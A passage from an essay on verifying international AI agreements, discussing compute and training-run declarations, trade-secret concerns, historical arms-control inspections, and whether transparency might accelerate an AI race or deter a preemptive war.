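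Daley hopes only to slow it. His main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring equipment should separate the compliance result from all other information. The inspected side should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Minimal-disclosure methods might help with this, but they cannot control what a rival's intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

He would also have experts try to defeat the system under assumptions both sides had agreed on, and publish how much uncertainty remains without explaining how to cheat. Opponents would then find it harder to present every conceivable way of cheating as a new discovery, though they could still reject the experts.

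Joint experiments could begin before any treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI developers will not wait two decades, so Daley proposes short trials that participants can revise quickly. He also wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance, because it is too late for a warning if inspectors discover a forbidden run after the company has copied the model.

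### Leaders, laggards and companies

An exchange of warnings appeals most to two countries that expect to stay close in AI development, because each avoids unpleasant surprises without giving up a lasting advantage. Daley acknowledges that a country that expects its lead to become permanent has much less reason to join. The country behind may welcome the warning.

Coe and Vaynman's model allows for a deal even then. If monitoring revealed only compliance, the two sides could always find terms that left both better off, however large the advantage from cheating, because they would save the cost of arming and of responding to it. But the side that gives up an option needs something in return. A leader in AI might want trade concessions, or a promise that nobody will attack its data centres, though it might reasonably doubt that any such promise would last.

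The country that is behind may also want secrecy. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. If China disclosed a low total, Washington would similarly see that its export controls were working and have more reason to tighten them. Vaynman and Volpe note that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States. But the United States already assumes that China is behind, so Beijing might lose little by publishing a rough total.

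Companies have their own reasons to object. During the negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear technology. An AI company has even more reason to worry, since a competitor could use a stolen training method without building a factory. The AI company would also bear most of the loss from a leak, while everyone would share the benefits of an agreement.

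The usual answer is to have an independent body see the secrets and report only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman list this among the ways to ease their trade-off, but both sides must trust the body to be impartial and to keep spies out. The CIA, for example, penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Companies have a good case for keeping training code and detailed records inside the data centre, but a much weaker one for refusing to tell their own government how many chips they own, since a competitor could do little with that number.

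### Could openness speed up a race, or prevent an attack?

Some people would object that all these disclosures would speed up the race. A government that learned its rival's methods could catch up faster, which is a good reason to withhold methods. A government that learned it was six months behind might spend heavily on AI, but this danger is less clear, because a government with no figures may assume the worst and race anyway. It might slow down if its rival's declaration showed a smaller programme than it feared.

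Advance notices of training runs are harder to defend because they reveal a company's plans. Delaying them by six months would protect the plans but defeat the purpose of giving notice. A better compromise would be to declare the run's site and rough size beforehand, but not its purpose or design.

A stronger argument for openness is that it could prevent a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country that feared this might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The paper treats openness as one of several measures. For example, the Defense Department could be more open by no longer using an exemption that keeps certain secret programmes out of its normal reports to Congress, at least for weapons developed with AI.

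They note that a rival would have to believe three things to be sure of the threat: that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy others. Suppose Beijing puts these chances at 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The overall chance is then 10%. Even a modest reduction in that chance might make war seem not worth the risk.

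Declarations of chips and training runs mainly affect Beijing's belief that the United States is on course. If they lead Beijing to lower its estimate of that chance from 40% to 10%, the overall figure falls to 2.5%. But if they reveal an unexpectedly large American lead and the estimate rises to 80%, the overall figure doubles to 20%. Patell and Guest recognise a similar risk in their own proposals, because new rules for secret AI weapons could suggest that such weapons are close, but they think the benefits probably outweigh it.

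Declarations reveal much less about intentions. Patell and Guest point out that a government might behave well only until it had a decisive advantage, or that a new president might want different things. The United States also could not easily show that it had no secret system more powerful than those it declared.

West Germany's experience with nuclear inspections offers some support for openness. Its officials worried about industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections gave the Soviet Union less reason to attack, by letting it confirm that they were not secretly building a bomb. But those inspections came with a promise not to build one. Exchanging AI data without any limit on AI would offer less reassurance, because each government would see what the other could do but not where it intended to stop. A study of verification from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute,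 describes a stronger Soviet objection, that monitoring without disarmament was tantamount to espionage.
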